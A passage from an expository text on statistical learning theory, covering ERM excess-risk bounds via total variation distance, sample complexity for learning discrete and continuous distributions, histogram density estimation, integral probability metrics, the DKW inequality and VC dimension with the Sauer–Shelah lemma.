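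A learner who has a value for ε can also use the formula to rule out some hypotheses. If the empirical risk of h is more than 2ε above the minimum, h cannot be the best in H, since its true risk is higher than that of ĥ. With ε = 0.05 and a smallest training error of 0.30, only hypotheses with training errors of at most 0.40 remain candidates.

### Approximate minimisers

If the learner finds a hypothesis ĥ whose empirical risk is within η of the minimum, the inequality R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h*) becomes R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h*) + η. The rest of the proof does not change, so the excess risk is at most 2ε + η.

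This version matters because finding an exact minimiser can be very hard. Blanchard (2025), in *Lecture notes*, describes exact ERM for linear classifiers under the 0–1 loss as "at best cumbersome and at worst quite intractable", and adds that practitioners almost never use it. A linear classifier separates the two labels with a straight line, or with a plane in higher dimensions. Moving the line slightly usually changes none of the predictions on the sample, so the training error is constant between jumps, and methods that reduce the error by following its slope don't work. If the direction of the line is fixed, the problem is easy, because the learner can sort the observations along one axis and try one position in each gap. Otherwise, practitioners often minimise a smoother loss, such as that of logistic regression.

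A minimiser of another loss may have a large η under the 0–1 loss, and the learner usually cannot calculate η without knowing the minimum. But the inequality R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε holds for any hypothesis, however the learner found it. If ε is 0.01 and a classifier has a training error of 3%, its risk is at most 4%, whether or not another classifier in H would have done better.

### Losses with a different range

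If losses lie between a and b, the lemma limits each error to (b − a)ε, so the excess risk is at most 2(b − a)ε. For the squared loss on birth weights, which has a range of 36 kg², a TV distance of 0.01 guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.72 kg². In the poisonous papaya example, the bound is 2 × 5,000 × 0.001 = 10. The actual excess risk was 4, because the sample risk of "always eat" was 5 below its true risk and 1 below the sample risk of "never eat", which was correct.

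A wider range also requires more data. In an exercise on finite classes, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David ask readers to prove a bound on the necessary sample size that grows with (b − a)².

### The realisable case

In the realisable case, h* has a risk of 0, so it makes no mistakes on a sample from P, except with probability zero. Its empirical risk is 0, and therefore so is that of ĥ. The inequality R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε then gives

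R(ĥ) ≤ ε.

One ε is enough because the risk of h* on the sample cannot exceed its risk under P. This bound can be reached. Suppose that all papayas are tasty and that the sample differs from P only in lacking a rare variety that makes up one papaya in 1,000, so that TV is 0.001. A hypothesis that calls only the rare variety tasteless makes no mistakes on the sample, so ERM may select it, and its risk under P is also 0.001.

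The improvement depends on Q being the distribution of a sample from P. Suppose again that all papayas are tasty and 20% are firm, but an assistant records half of the firm ones as tasteless. The recorded distribution is at TV distance 0.1 from P. Under it, "all are tasty" is wrong on the 10% of papayas that are firm and falsely recorded, and "only soft ones are tasty" is wrong on the 10% that are firm and correctly recorded. The two hypotheses tie, and if the learner picks the second, its excess risk under P is 0.2, or 2ε.

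### Near the best in the class, but not necessarily good

The guarantee limits only the excess risk, which can be 0 even if every rule in the class is bad. In the memoriser's problem, where 80% of labels are positive, suppose H contains only the rule "always negative". ERM then has an excess risk of 0, but the rule is wrong 80% of the time. The best rule outside H has a risk of 0.2, so the approximation error is 0.6. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the whole 0.8 the approximation error, including the 0.2 that no rule could avoid, and note that other authors subtract the 0.2.

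The smallest training error is within ε of the smallest risk in H, so if it is high, even the best hypothesis in H is poor. Sterkenburg counts this warning of a bad class as a second justification for ERM. But a high training error does not show whether a larger class would do better. A smallest training error of 0.45 could mean that H lacks a good rule, or that the labels are nearly as random as coin tosses.

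When the TV distance is small, the learner can avoid the usual trade-off between approximation error and estimation error by letting H contain every possible rule. The approximation error is then 0, and the rule ERM picks has an error within 2ε of the lowest possible. *Beyond Rational Illusion* uses the theorem in this form, with the minimum taken over all classifiers.

The no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book shows that learners cannot rely on this in general. It covers any learning algorithm for yes-or-no labels and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such algorithm and sample size, there is a distribution on which some rule has zero risk, but the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a hypothesis with a risk of at least 1/8. The proof uses 2n equally likely inputs whose labels follow an unknown rule. The sample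 contains at most n of these inputs, and since the rule could be anything, their labels give no information about the labels of the rest.

The theorem is consistent with the 2ε guarantee. In this construction, the inputs missing from the sample have a total probability of at least ½, so TV(P̂, P) is at least ½, and even the stronger bound for the realisable case allows a risk of ½.

Learners who cannot count on a small TV distance therefore have to restrict H using what they know about the problem. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's exercises, a learner predicts heart attacks using either a rectangle defined by blood pressure and body-mass index alone, or one that also uses age, physical activity and income. The class with five measurements can contain a better rule, but with few patients the learner is more likely to choose a bad rule from it.

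### Similar risks, different predictions

ĥ can also have a small excess risk without resembling h*. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.501. Always predicting heads and always predicting tails are hypotheses that disagree on every toss, but their risks differ by only 0.002.

Under the squared loss, van der Laan shows that the two must be similar if H is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. In that case

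R(h) − R(h*) ≥ E[(h(X) − h*(X))²] for every h in H,

where X is a random input. An excess risk of 0.01 kg² in predicting birth weights therefore means that the predictions of ĥ and h* differ by at most 0.1 kg in root mean square. For other losses the same kind of result holds if the risk curves upwards steeply enough around its minimum.

In the coin example, the excess risk is much smaller when H is convex. Suppose heads is recorded as 1 and tails as 0, the loss is squared, and H contains every constant prediction between 0 and 1. The best prediction for the coin with a heads probability of 0.55 is then 0.55, and ERM on the evenly split sample predicts 0.50. The excess risk is (0.55 − 0.50)² = 0.0025, far below the limit of 0.10. If H contains only the predictions 0 and 1, it is not convex, and ERM may again choose the wrong one, which gives an excess risk of 0.10.

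### The value of ε

All of these bounds depend on ε = TV(P̂, P), which the learner cannot calculate from the sample because P is unknown. For example, 100 tosses with 50 heads give ε = 0 if the coin is fair and ε = 0.05 if it lands heads with probability 0.55. To apply the theorem, the learner needs an upper limit on ε that holds with high probability over the random draw of the sample. For TV, this limit depends on the number of observations and the number of different outcomes P allows.

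## How close a sample comes to its source in total variation

If P has only k possible outcomes, the expected TV distance between P̂ and P after n independent observations is at most ½√(k/n). If P has a countably infinite set of outcomes, such as the positive integers, the distance still shrinks to zero as n grows, though the convergence can be extremely slow. For continuous data the distance is 1 at every sample size, so the 2ε guarantee gives no information unless the learner replaces P̂ with a smoothed version of the sample.

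### Finitely many outcomes

Suppose the visitor sorts papayas into five colours and ten grades of softness. With the label, tasty or not, this makes 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 possible outcomes. Let pⱼ be the probability of outcome j under P, and let p̂ⱼ be its share of the sample.

Berend and Kontorovich start with a single outcome. In n independent draws, the number of times that outcome j occurs has a variance of n·pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so the standard deviation of its share p̂ⱼ is √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/n). The average size of a deviation is never larger than the standard deviation. Therefore

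E|p̂ⱼ − pⱼ| ≤ √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/n) ≤ √(pⱼ/n).

Adding this up over all k outcomes gives

E Σ |p̂ⱼ − pⱼ| ≤ (√p₁ + … + √pₖ) / √n.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Each root is then √(1/k), and the k roots add up to √k. The expected summed difference is therefore at most √(k/n), and since TV is half the summed difference,

E[TV(P̂, P)] ≤ ½ · √(k/n).

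With 100 outcomes and 10,000 papayas, the expected distance is at most 0.05.

An average does not rule out an unlucky sample. For that, Berend and Kontorovich use McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity that no single observation can change by much. If one papaya in the sample changes from one outcome to another, one share falls by 1/n and another rises by 1/n, so TV changes by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then limits the probability that TV exceeds its expected value by t or more to exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

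TV(P̂, P) ≤ ½ · √(k/n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For the 10,000 papayas and 95% confidence, the second term is √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.012. TV is then at most about 0.062, and ERM's excess risk is at most about 0.125. This bound on excess risk holds for every class of hypotheses about colour and softness, including the class of all possible rules.

The second term does not depend on k. It is almost the same as the margin Hoeffding's inequality gives for one fixed hypothesis, so nearly all of the extra margin needed to cover every hypothesis at once comes from the first term.

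A simpler argument can give a much weaker bound. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 100 outcomes separately and adding up the 100 margins limits the summed difference to about 2.04 for 10,000 papayas and 95% confidence. This is useless because the sum can never exceed 2. The bound is so loose because it adds up the worst cases for all the outcomes, whose errors are rarely all large together.

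Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives another short proof that applies Hoeffding's inequality to events instead of outcomes. With k outcomes there are 2ᵏ events. For each of them, the probability that its share of the sample exceeds its true probability by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens for at least one event is at most the sum of these 2ᵏ probabilities. It is therefore at most δ if

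n ≥ ( k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / (2ε²).

We only need to consider errors in one direction, because if an event's share is too low, its complement's share is too high by the same amount. For the 10,000 papayas, this proof gives a limit of 0.060, slightly better than the first proof's 0.062. When k is large, the first proof gives the smaller limit, because its main term is 0.5 · √(k/n), compared with about 0.59 · √(k/n) for the second.

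Both limits are close to the truth in the worst case. If the 100 outcomes are equally likely, each count is approximately normal, so its average absolute deviation is about 80% of its standard deviation. The expected TV distance is then about 0.040, compared with the limit of 0.05. A sample can be much closer to its source when the distribution is uneven. Suppose one outcome has probability 0.901 and the other 99 have probability 0.001 each. The square roots of the probabilities then add up to about 4.1 instead of 10, so the expected distance is 0.02 or less.

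### The number of observations needed

Both proofs imply that the number of observations needed for a TV distance of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most a constant times

(k + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Canonne states that no method of estimating P from a sample can improve on this order. The log(1/δ) term is necessary even for a coin, where k is 2, because a learner needs more tosses to be nearly certain of the coin's bias.

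The part with k comes from Assouad's lemma, a standard tool for proving lower bounds. Suppose the outcomes are split into k/2 pairs of equal total probability, and a coin toss for each pair decides which of its two outcomes is slightly more likely, by a proportion comparable to ε. Observations from one pair give no information about another, so the learner faces k/2 separate problems. Finding the favoured outcome in a pair takes about 1/ε² observations from that pair, but only a fraction 2/k of the sample comes from it. With far fewer than k/ε² observations, the learner therefore gets a substantial fraction of the pairs wrong, and these errors add up to a TV distance of order ε.

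Because the guarantee depends on k, it requires a very large sample even for modest inputs. If each input consists of 20 yes-or-no measurements, there are 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million. An outcome is an input together with its label, so if the label is also yes or no, k is 2²¹, or 2,097,152. To bring ½ · √(k/n) down to 0.05, n has to be 100 times k, or about 210 million observations. Asking for 95% confidence adds less than 0.0001 to that 0.05, so the excess risk is at most about 0.10.

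By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 observations are enough to estimate the risk of one fixed hypothesis to within 0.05 with the same confidence. Each additional yes-or-no measurement doubles the 210 million but leaves the 738 unchanged. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 such measurements, which raises the 210 million to about 2 × 10⁷⁹.

k only has to count the outcomes with positive probability. If every input always has the same label, at most 2²⁰ outcomes can occur, and the required sample size falls to about 105 million. The learner does not have to know which outcomes these are.

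When the sample is too small, most of the distance comes from outcomes that are missing from it. Suppose the 2²⁰ inputs are equally likely, each always has the same label, and the learner has one million observations. Every outcome then has a probability slightly below one in a million. Any outcome in the sample has a share of at least one in a million, which is more than its probability, so P exceeds P̂ only on the missing outcomes. Since TV is the total surplus of P over P̂, it equals the total probability of the missing outcomes, which is about 0.385 on average.

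If H contains every rule, ERM may mislabel all of the inputs missing from the sample, so its risk can be as high as 0.385, the limit for the realisable case.

### Infinitely many separate outcomes

A distribution on the positive whole numbers has no finite k, but P̂ still converges to P in TV. Some finite set of outcomes has at least 99% of the probability. As n grows, the shares of these outcomes in the sample converge to their probabilities, so the remaining outcomes have a combined share of at most about 1%. However the sample divides that share among them, they add no more than about 0.01 to TV. The same argument works for any percentage below 100%, so the distance goes to zero.

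How fast a sample approaches its source depends on how quickly the probabilities fall. The inequality with the sum of square roots also holds for an infinite list, so if √p₁ + √p₂ + … is finite, the expected distance is at most half that sum divided by √n. Suppose a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the number of tosses is recorded. The probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛, …, and their square roots add up to 2.414. For 10,000 such records, the expected TV distance is at most 0.012. The square of 2.414 is about 5.8, so the bound is the same as for a distribution with about six outcomes.

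If the sum of the square roots is infinite, Berend and Kontorovich split the outcomes at a probability of 1/n. The rarer outcomes contribute at most their total probability to the expected TV distance. The others contribute at most half the sum of their square roots, divided by √n. The limit is therefore

E[TV(P̂, P)] ≤ Σ pⱼ (over pⱼ < 1/n) + (1/(2√n)) · Σ √pⱼ (over pⱼ ≥ 1/n).

For example, let pⱼ be proportional to 1/j². The sum of the square roots is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. For n = 10,000, the division between rarer and more common outcomes falls near j = 78. The rarer outcomes contribute about 0.008 to the bound and the others about 0.019, so the expected distance is at most about 0.027. This bound shrinks only slightly more slowly than 1/√n.

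The TV distance shrinks far more slowly for other distributions. If pⱼ is proportional to 1/(j·(ln j)²) for j from 2 upwards, the total probability of outcomes with probability below 1/n shrinks roughly like 1/ln n, and so does the TV distance. Halving the distance then requires squaring the sample size, so starting from 10,000 observations, it takes about 100 million to halve the distance and about 10¹⁶ to halve it again.

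Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rate of convergence, however slow, holds for every distribution. Given any sequence of numbers that decreases to zero, one can choose the probabilities one after another so that, for every n, the outcomes rarer than 1/n have a total probability above the nth number, up to a constant factor. They also prove that the expected distance is never far below the upper bound in the formula, so the expected distance itself can shrink this slowly.

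Devroye and Györfi cite a 1994 theorem by Györfi, Páli and van der Meulen about KL divergence on such lists. For any method of estimating distributions on the positive whole numbers, there is a distribution P with finite entropy whose KL divergence from the estimate is infinite at every sample size. In TV, however, the empirical distribution converges for every distribution on the positive whole numbers.

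### A limit computed from the sample

A learner who doesn't know how quickly the probabilities fall cannot choose a sufficient sample size in advance. For any n, there is a uniform distribution over so many outcomes that n observations miss almost all of them. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, therefore give a limit that the learner computes after drawing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

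TV(P̂, P) ≤ (1/√n) · Σ √p̂ⱼ + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The formula replaces the unknown probabilities with the shares in the sample, and it holds for every distribution over a finite or infinite list of outcomes. For 10,000 records of the number of tosses needed to get heads, the first term is about 0.024 and the second, at 95% confidence, is 0.041. The learner can conclude that TV is at most about 0.065 and that ERM has an excess risk of at most about 0.13.

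Not knowing k makes the limit moderately looser. For 10,000 papayas spread evenly over 100 outcomes, the limit computed from the sample is about 0.141, whereas a learner who knows that k is 100 can use 0.062.

In the proof, we toss a fair coin to mark each observation plus or minus, then choose the event with the largest excess of plus signs over minus signs. If an outcome occurs m times, the numbers of plus and minus signs it receives typically differ by about √m. Because the event can include or exclude each outcome freely, these differences add up across outcomes, giving the sum of square roots. The expected excess, divided by n, is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the set of events. It measures how closely the events can match purely random labels.

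Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, with the first term divided by about 5.7 and the second subtracted. No other estimate paired with a computable bound can do better for all distributions by more than a constant factor.

If the n observations are all different, each share is 1/n and the first term equals n · √(1/n) / √n = 1. The limit then gives no information, since TV never exceeds 1. A small sample from a long list can have no repeated values, and continuous data have none at any sample size.

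### Continuous data

Suppose the visitor weighs each papaya on a perfectly precise scale. Weight is continuous, so any particular exact weight has probability zero under P. Let A be the set of the n observations in the sample. All of the sample lies in A, so P̂(A) = 1. But A contains only finitely many points, each with probability zero, so P(A) = 0. Therefore

TV(P̂, P) ≥ |P̂(A) − P(A)| = 1.

TV cannot exceed 1, so it equals 1 whether the sample has ten papayas or ten billion. The 2ε guarantee then bounds the excess risk by 2, which is no help because excess risk can never exceed 1. In the memoriser's problem, where the distance had to be at least 0.8, it is 1.

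One continuous measurement is enough to make TV equal 1, whatever the other measurements are. If only part of the distribution is continuous, TV is at least the probability of that part. Suppose the scale fails for 20% of papayas and records a weight of zero. The event "the weight is above zero and not in the sample" has probability 0.8 under P and 0 under P̂, so TV is at least 0.8 however many papayas the visitor weighs.

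Real scales round their readings, so recorded data always have finitely many outcomes, but k may be enormous. Three measurements with 1,000 possible values each, together with a yes-or-no label, make two billion outcomes. Bringing the sample within a TV distance of 0.05 of its source then takes about 200 billion observations. Coarser rounding reduces the number of observations needed, but the learner can no longer use hypotheses that distinguish between values rounded to the same number.

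### No estimate converges for every distribution

Devroye and Györfi proved in 1990 that no other way of estimating P from a sample works in general either. For any procedure that turns a sample of any size into an estimated distribution, there is a distribution P for which, with probability one, the estimate is more than ¼ away from P in TV at every sample size.

Their proof uses numbers with infinitely many digits, each 0 or 1. An infinite list b of zeros and ones determines the distribution of these numbers. The kth digit is always 0 if the kth entry of b is 0, and a fair coin toss decides it if the entry is 1. Different lists therefore give different distributions.

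The event that the kth digit is 0 has probability 1 if the kth entry of b is 0, and ½ if the entry is 1. An estimate less than ¼ from the true distribution in total variation gives this event a probability above ¾ in the first case and below ¾ in the second. Such an estimate would therefore determine every entry of b.

No finite sample makes this possible. Suppose fair coin tosses also determine the entries of b. With probability 1/2ⁿ, a random digit is 0 in all n observations and looks exactly like a fixed one. Even the best guess about an entry of b is therefore wrong with probability ½ · 1/2ⁿ. For ten observations this is 1 in 2,048, but the probability of at least one mistake among 10,000 entries is above 99%. Since b has infinitely many entries, the probability that at least one guess is wrong is 1. This holds at every sample size, so there is at least one fixed list b for which the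 procedure never comes close.

The theorem holds however the procedure uses the data and however much computation it performs. But the proof uses unusual distributions. For a typical list b, every single number has probability zero, yet all the probability lies in a set of total length zero. Such a distribution has no density, meaning that there is no curve for which the area under it over each interval is the probability of that interval.

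### Smoothing the sample

If P has a density, the learner can replace P̂ with a histogram. The learner divides the range of the data into cells, gives each cell a probability equal to its share of the sample, as P̂ does, and spreads that probability evenly over the cell. The resulting distribution Q gives any finite set of points probability zero, as P does, so Q and P agree on the set of sampled points, the event that made the TV between P̂ and P equal to 1.

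Devroye and Györfi present Abou-Jaoude's 1976 theorem that the histogram converges to P in TV for every density. The cells must shrink to zero width as n grows, and the number of cells in any bounded region must grow more slowly than n. The proof separates the flattening error from the sampling error. The flattening error is the TV distance between P and a version of P that is flat within each cell. It vanishes as the cells shrink, because a continuous curve can approximate any density. The sampling error comes from estimating each cell's probability from the sample. The m cells act as outcomes, so its expected value is at most ½ · √(m/n), as in the finite case.

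Suppose a density rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 over the interval from 0 to 1, and the interval is divided into m cells of equal width. The density differs from its average within each cell by 1/(2m) on average, so the flattening error is half of that, 1/(4m). The limits for 10,000 observations are as follows.

| Cells | Flattening error | Limit on expected sampling error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
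| 5 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.158 | 0.158 |

Wide cells blur the density, and narrow cells contain too few observations. The sum is smallest when m is close to the cube root of n, about 22 here, where it equals 0.75 divided by that cube root. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many observations, compared with 100 times as many when there are finitely many outcomes.

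For densities on an interval with a known limit on their slope, no method can improve on this order, according to Devroye's *A Course in Density Estimation* (1987). The error falls more slowly when each observation consists of more measurements. For smooth densities of d measurements, Devroye and Györfi give a histogram error of order n^(−1/(d+2)). With ten measurements, halving the error takes about 4,100 (2¹²) times as many observations.

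The range of the data can be infinite. Applying a reversible transformation to all outcomes does not change TV, because each event keeps its probability under both distributions. A learner can therefore convert each measurement x to x/(1 + |x|), which always lies between −1 and 1, make a histogram of the converted values, and convert the histogram back to the original scale.

For labelled data, the learner makes a separate histogram of the inputs for each label. Q then gives each combination of cell and label its share of the sample. The learner chooses the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss under Q. This is no longer ERM, but the 2ε guarantee still applies, where ε is the TV distance between P and Q. If H contains every rule and the loss is 0–1, the method predicts the majority label in each cell.

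Memorising has no advantage under Q, because the memoriser's stored points have total probability zero under Q, as they do under P. Its expected loss under Q is the share of positive labels in the sample, about 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for "always positive". Ten cells and two labels give 20 combinations. The inputs in that problem are uniform, so P is flat within each combination and there is no flattening error. With 10,000 observations, Q is then within about 0.035 of P with 95% confidence, so the excess risk is at most 0.07, even if H contains every possible rule.

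### Densities that take arbitrarily long to learn

The calculation for the memoriser's problem relies on knowing that P is flat within each cell. A learner who knows only that an estimate converges for every density cannot work out how many observations are enough. Devroye proves that, for any sample size and any method of estimation, the expected TV distance for the least favourable density is at least ½. This holds even if the learner knows that the data lie between 0 and 1 and that the density never exceeds 2.

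The proof divides the interval into far more cells than there are observations. In each cell, the density is 2 on one half and 0 on the other, and a coin toss decides which half is which. Almost all cells contain no observations, so the learner cannot tell which half of them has the probability. Guessing a density of 1 everywhere gives a distance of ½ from the truth, and no other guess does better on average.

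Smoothness alone does not guarantee a rate either, because a smooth density can spread its probability over an unlimited range. A guarantee requires limits on both the density's roughness and its spread.

Devroye's result allows the least favourable density to change with the sample size, but a single density can also be hard to estimate at every sample size. Devroye showed in 1983 that for any method of estimation and any sequence of numbers decreasing to zero, however slowly, there is a density whose expected error exceeds the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. Birgé (1986), in *On Estimating a Density Using Hellinger Distance and Some Other Strange Facts*, strengthened this to every sample size, provided that the sequence starts at a small enough value. Devroye (1995), in *Another proof of a slow convergence result of Birgé*, gave a short proof using densities on the interval from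 0 to 1 that never exceed 2.

For separate outcomes, the learner can use Cohen and colleagues' result to compute a limit on the error from the sample. There is no similar result for densities. Suppose the interval is divided into ten billion equal cells, P is spread evenly over a randomly chosen half of each cell, and the learner has 10,000 observations. The probability that any two of them fall in the same cell is about 0.5%. If none do, the sample looks exactly like one from the uniform distribution, because each observation is in a random half of a random cell. A histogram with 20 bins would be close to P if P were uniform, but it is typically ½ away from the jagged density. Any limit computed from the sample has to cover both possibilities, so it can hardly ever be below ½, even when P is uniform.

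A hypothesis that errs exactly where the jagged density is 2 has a risk of 1, while the histogram gives it an expected loss of about ½. This error affects a learner only if its class H contains rules with billions of separate pieces. The rectangles in the papaya example cannot follow such a pattern, but the pattern still contributes to TV.

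## Comparing distributions only where the hypotheses differ

A difference between P and P̂ can affect ERM only if it changes the risk of some hypothesis in H, but TV counts every difference. For continuous data, TV is 1 because P̂ gives the set of sampled points probability 1 and P gives it probability 0, even though no rectangle in the papaya example contains exactly those points when the sample is large. We can instead use the largest difference between expected loss under P and under P̂ for any hypothesis in H. This distance is never larger than TV, is often far smaller, and still gives the 2ε guarantee.

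### A distance that depends on the class

For two distributions P and Q, let

d_H(P, Q) = sup |E_P[ℓ(h, z)] − E_Q[ℓ(h, z)]|, taken over all h in H.

If Q is the empirical distribution P̂, the two expected losses are R(h) and R̂(h), so d_H(P, P̂) is the uniform deviation.

Under the 0–1 loss, the risk of h is the probability of its error event, the set of observations on which h is wrong. So d_H has the same definition as TV, except that the maximum is only over the error events of hypotheses in H. Restricting the events cannot raise the maximum, so d_H is at most TV. For other losses between 0 and 1, the lemma on bounded functions gives the same bound.

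Suppose that colour is independent of softness and taste, and that a sample matches P except that yellow papayas are 10 percentage points too common and green ones 10 points too rare. TV is then 0.1. If the hypotheses use only softness, every hypothesis's empirical risk equals its true risk, and d_H is 0. Hajek and Raginsky (2019) call d_H a seminorm in their lecture notes *ECE 543: Statistical Learning Theory* because it can be 0 for two different distributions.

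The same proof of the 2ε guarantee works with ε = d_H(P, P̂), because it uses only the risks of ĥ and h*, which both belong to H. Hajek and Raginsky state the underlying fact without reference to learning: if two functions never differ by more than ε, then at a minimiser of one, the other is within 2ε of its own minimum.

Unlike a limit on TV, a limit on d_H may no longer hold if the learner later enlarges H.

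### Integral probability metrics

d_H belongs to a family of distances called integral probability metrics. Each member has its own set F of functions, and the distance between P and Q is the largest difference |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all f in F. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, show how several well-known distances arise in this way.

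| Functions in F | Distance |
|---|---|
| all functions with values between 0 and 1 | total variation |
| functions that are 1 up to some point and 0 beyond it | Kolmogorov |
| functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance | Wasserstein |
| losses of the hypotheses in H | d_H |

For TV they allow values between −1 and 1, which doubles the result.

The Wasserstein distance also equals the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. If every papaya weighs 1 kg under P and 1.001 kg under Q, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 kg, but TV is 1. A small Wasserstein distance is enough for a learner whose losses all change gradually with the observation, but not for one whose hypotheses can switch from right to wrong between 1 kg and 1.001 kg.

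Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, one can estimate the Wasserstein distance by replacing the true distributions with empirical ones. This does not work for TV, because its set F is too large. *Quotient EM Under Misspecification* (Mallik, 2026) studies an algorithm for fitting models with unobserved variables and measures its error in an arbitrary integral probability metric. Mallik makes the same point about the whole family of these metrics, that no finite-sample guarantee can cover them all without some limit on the complexity of the functions involved.

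### Finitely many hypotheses

The simplest limit on complexity is a limit on the number of hypotheses. Let |H| be this number. By Hoeffding's inequality, each hypothesis has a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²) of an empirical risk that is off by ε or more. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

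Pr(uniform deviation ≥ ε) ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2nε²),

which is at most δ if

n ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

For 1,000 hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,120 observations, enough for ERM to have an excess risk of at most 0.10 with 95% confidence. With inputs of 20 yes-or-no measurements, the guarantee based on TV needed about 210 million observations for the same result. The 2,120 observations would also be enough if the inputs were images or exact weights, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes or any other feature of P.

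The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses. A single hypothesis takes 738 observations, a thousand take 2,120 and a million take about 3,500. But the class of all rules on 20 yes-or-no measurements contains 2 to the power 1,048,576 hypotheses, for which the formula gives 145 million observations, the same order of magnitude as for total variation.

The union bound is loose when several hypotheses fail on the same samples. For the 1,000 coin-toss rules tested on ten inputs, it limits the probability of at least one perfect score to 1,000/1,024, or 98%, while the true probability is 62%. The bound is much looser if the hypotheses resemble each other, because their empirical risks then tend to be wrong on the same samples. With infinitely many hypotheses, the sum is infinite and the bound is useless.

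### A threshold on a line

Suppose a papaya tastes good exactly when it weighs at least t grams, and the learner does not know t. H contains the rule "tasty if it weighs at least a grams" for every number a. Weight is continuous, so TV(P̂, P) is 1 at every sample size.

The rule with threshold a is wrong only for weights between a and t, so its error event is an interval. Let F(x) be the probability that a papaya weighs less than x, and F̂(x) the share of the sample that does. If a is below t, the rule's risk is F(t) − F(a) and its empirical risk is F̂(t) − F̂(a). These differ by at most the gap between F and F̂ at t plus the gap at a. The same holds if a is above t. The largest gap between F and F̂ is the Kolmogorov distance between P̂ and P for weights, so the uniform deviation is at most twice that distance.

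The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality limits this gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

sup |F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), taken over all x.

For 10,000 papayas and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.0136 and the uniform deviation at most 0.0272.

The right-hand side equals Hoeffding's margin for one threshold chosen in advance, so this bound covers infinitely many thresholds without a wider margin. According to *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024), Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the gap converges to zero. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz gave the first bound of this form in 1956, and in 1990 Massart found the best constant, which Birnbaum and McCarty had conjectured in 1958. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the inequality to draw a band around F̂ that contains the whole curve F with the chosen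 confidence.

A cruder approach treats H as finite. If a computer stores each threshold in 64 bits, it can represent at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the "discretization trick". For a uniform deviation of 0.05 with 95% confidence, the finite-class formula then gives a sample size of about 9,610, compared with about 2,950 from the bound on the gap. They recommend the trick for rough estimates, since its result depends on how the machine stores numbers.

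### Counting labellings instead of hypotheses

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, measured infinite classes in a way that does not depend on storage. Two thresholds with no sampled weight between them label the sample identically. A sample of n different weights leaves n + 1 gaps where a threshold can fall, counting the two ends, so the infinite class of thresholds can label the sample in only n + 1 ways.

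The growth function m(r) is the largest number of labellings that H can produce on any r points. For thresholds it is r + 1. For the class of all open sets on an interval, another example in the paper, it is 2ʳ, the number of possible labellings.

H shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no set of two, because none of these thresholds can label the lighter papaya tasty and the heavier one not tasty.

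| Hypothesis class | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| thresholds on a line | 1 |
| intervals on a line | 2 |
| half-planes, bounded by a straight line | 3 |
| rectangles on a chart of two measurements | 4 |
| boxes in a space of m measurements | 2m |
| rules that check the sign of sin(θx), for any θ | infinite |

The rectangles have sides parallel to the axes, and a rule labels the points inside its rectangle "tasty". The rules can label four points placed like the tips of a plus sign in every possible way. From any five points, we can pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest one, which leaves at least one point over. A rectangle that contains the picked points also contains any point left over, so no rule labels that point "tasteless" and the other four "tasty".

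In the heart-attack exercise, the rectangles based on two measurements have VC dimension 4 and the boxes based on five have VC dimension 10, which in both cases is the number of values that define a box. The sine rules are an exception. A single number θ defines each rule, yet the class shatters sets of every size, because a large θ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to pass above and below suitably placed points in any pattern.

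### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

If H has VC dimension d, it cannot produce all 2ʳ labellings of r points once r exceeds d. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that the number then falls far below 2ʳ:

m(r) ≤ C(r, 0) + C(r, 1) + … + C(r, d),

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of r. For r ≥ d, the sum is at most (er/d)ᵈ, where e is about 2.718. Rectangles can therefore label 20 points in at most 6,196 ways out of 1,048,576.

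Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive the lemma from a stronger claim, that the number of labellings H produces on a set of points is at most the number of subsets it shatters, including the empty subset. No shattered subset has more than d points, so the sum above counts every subset that could be shattered.

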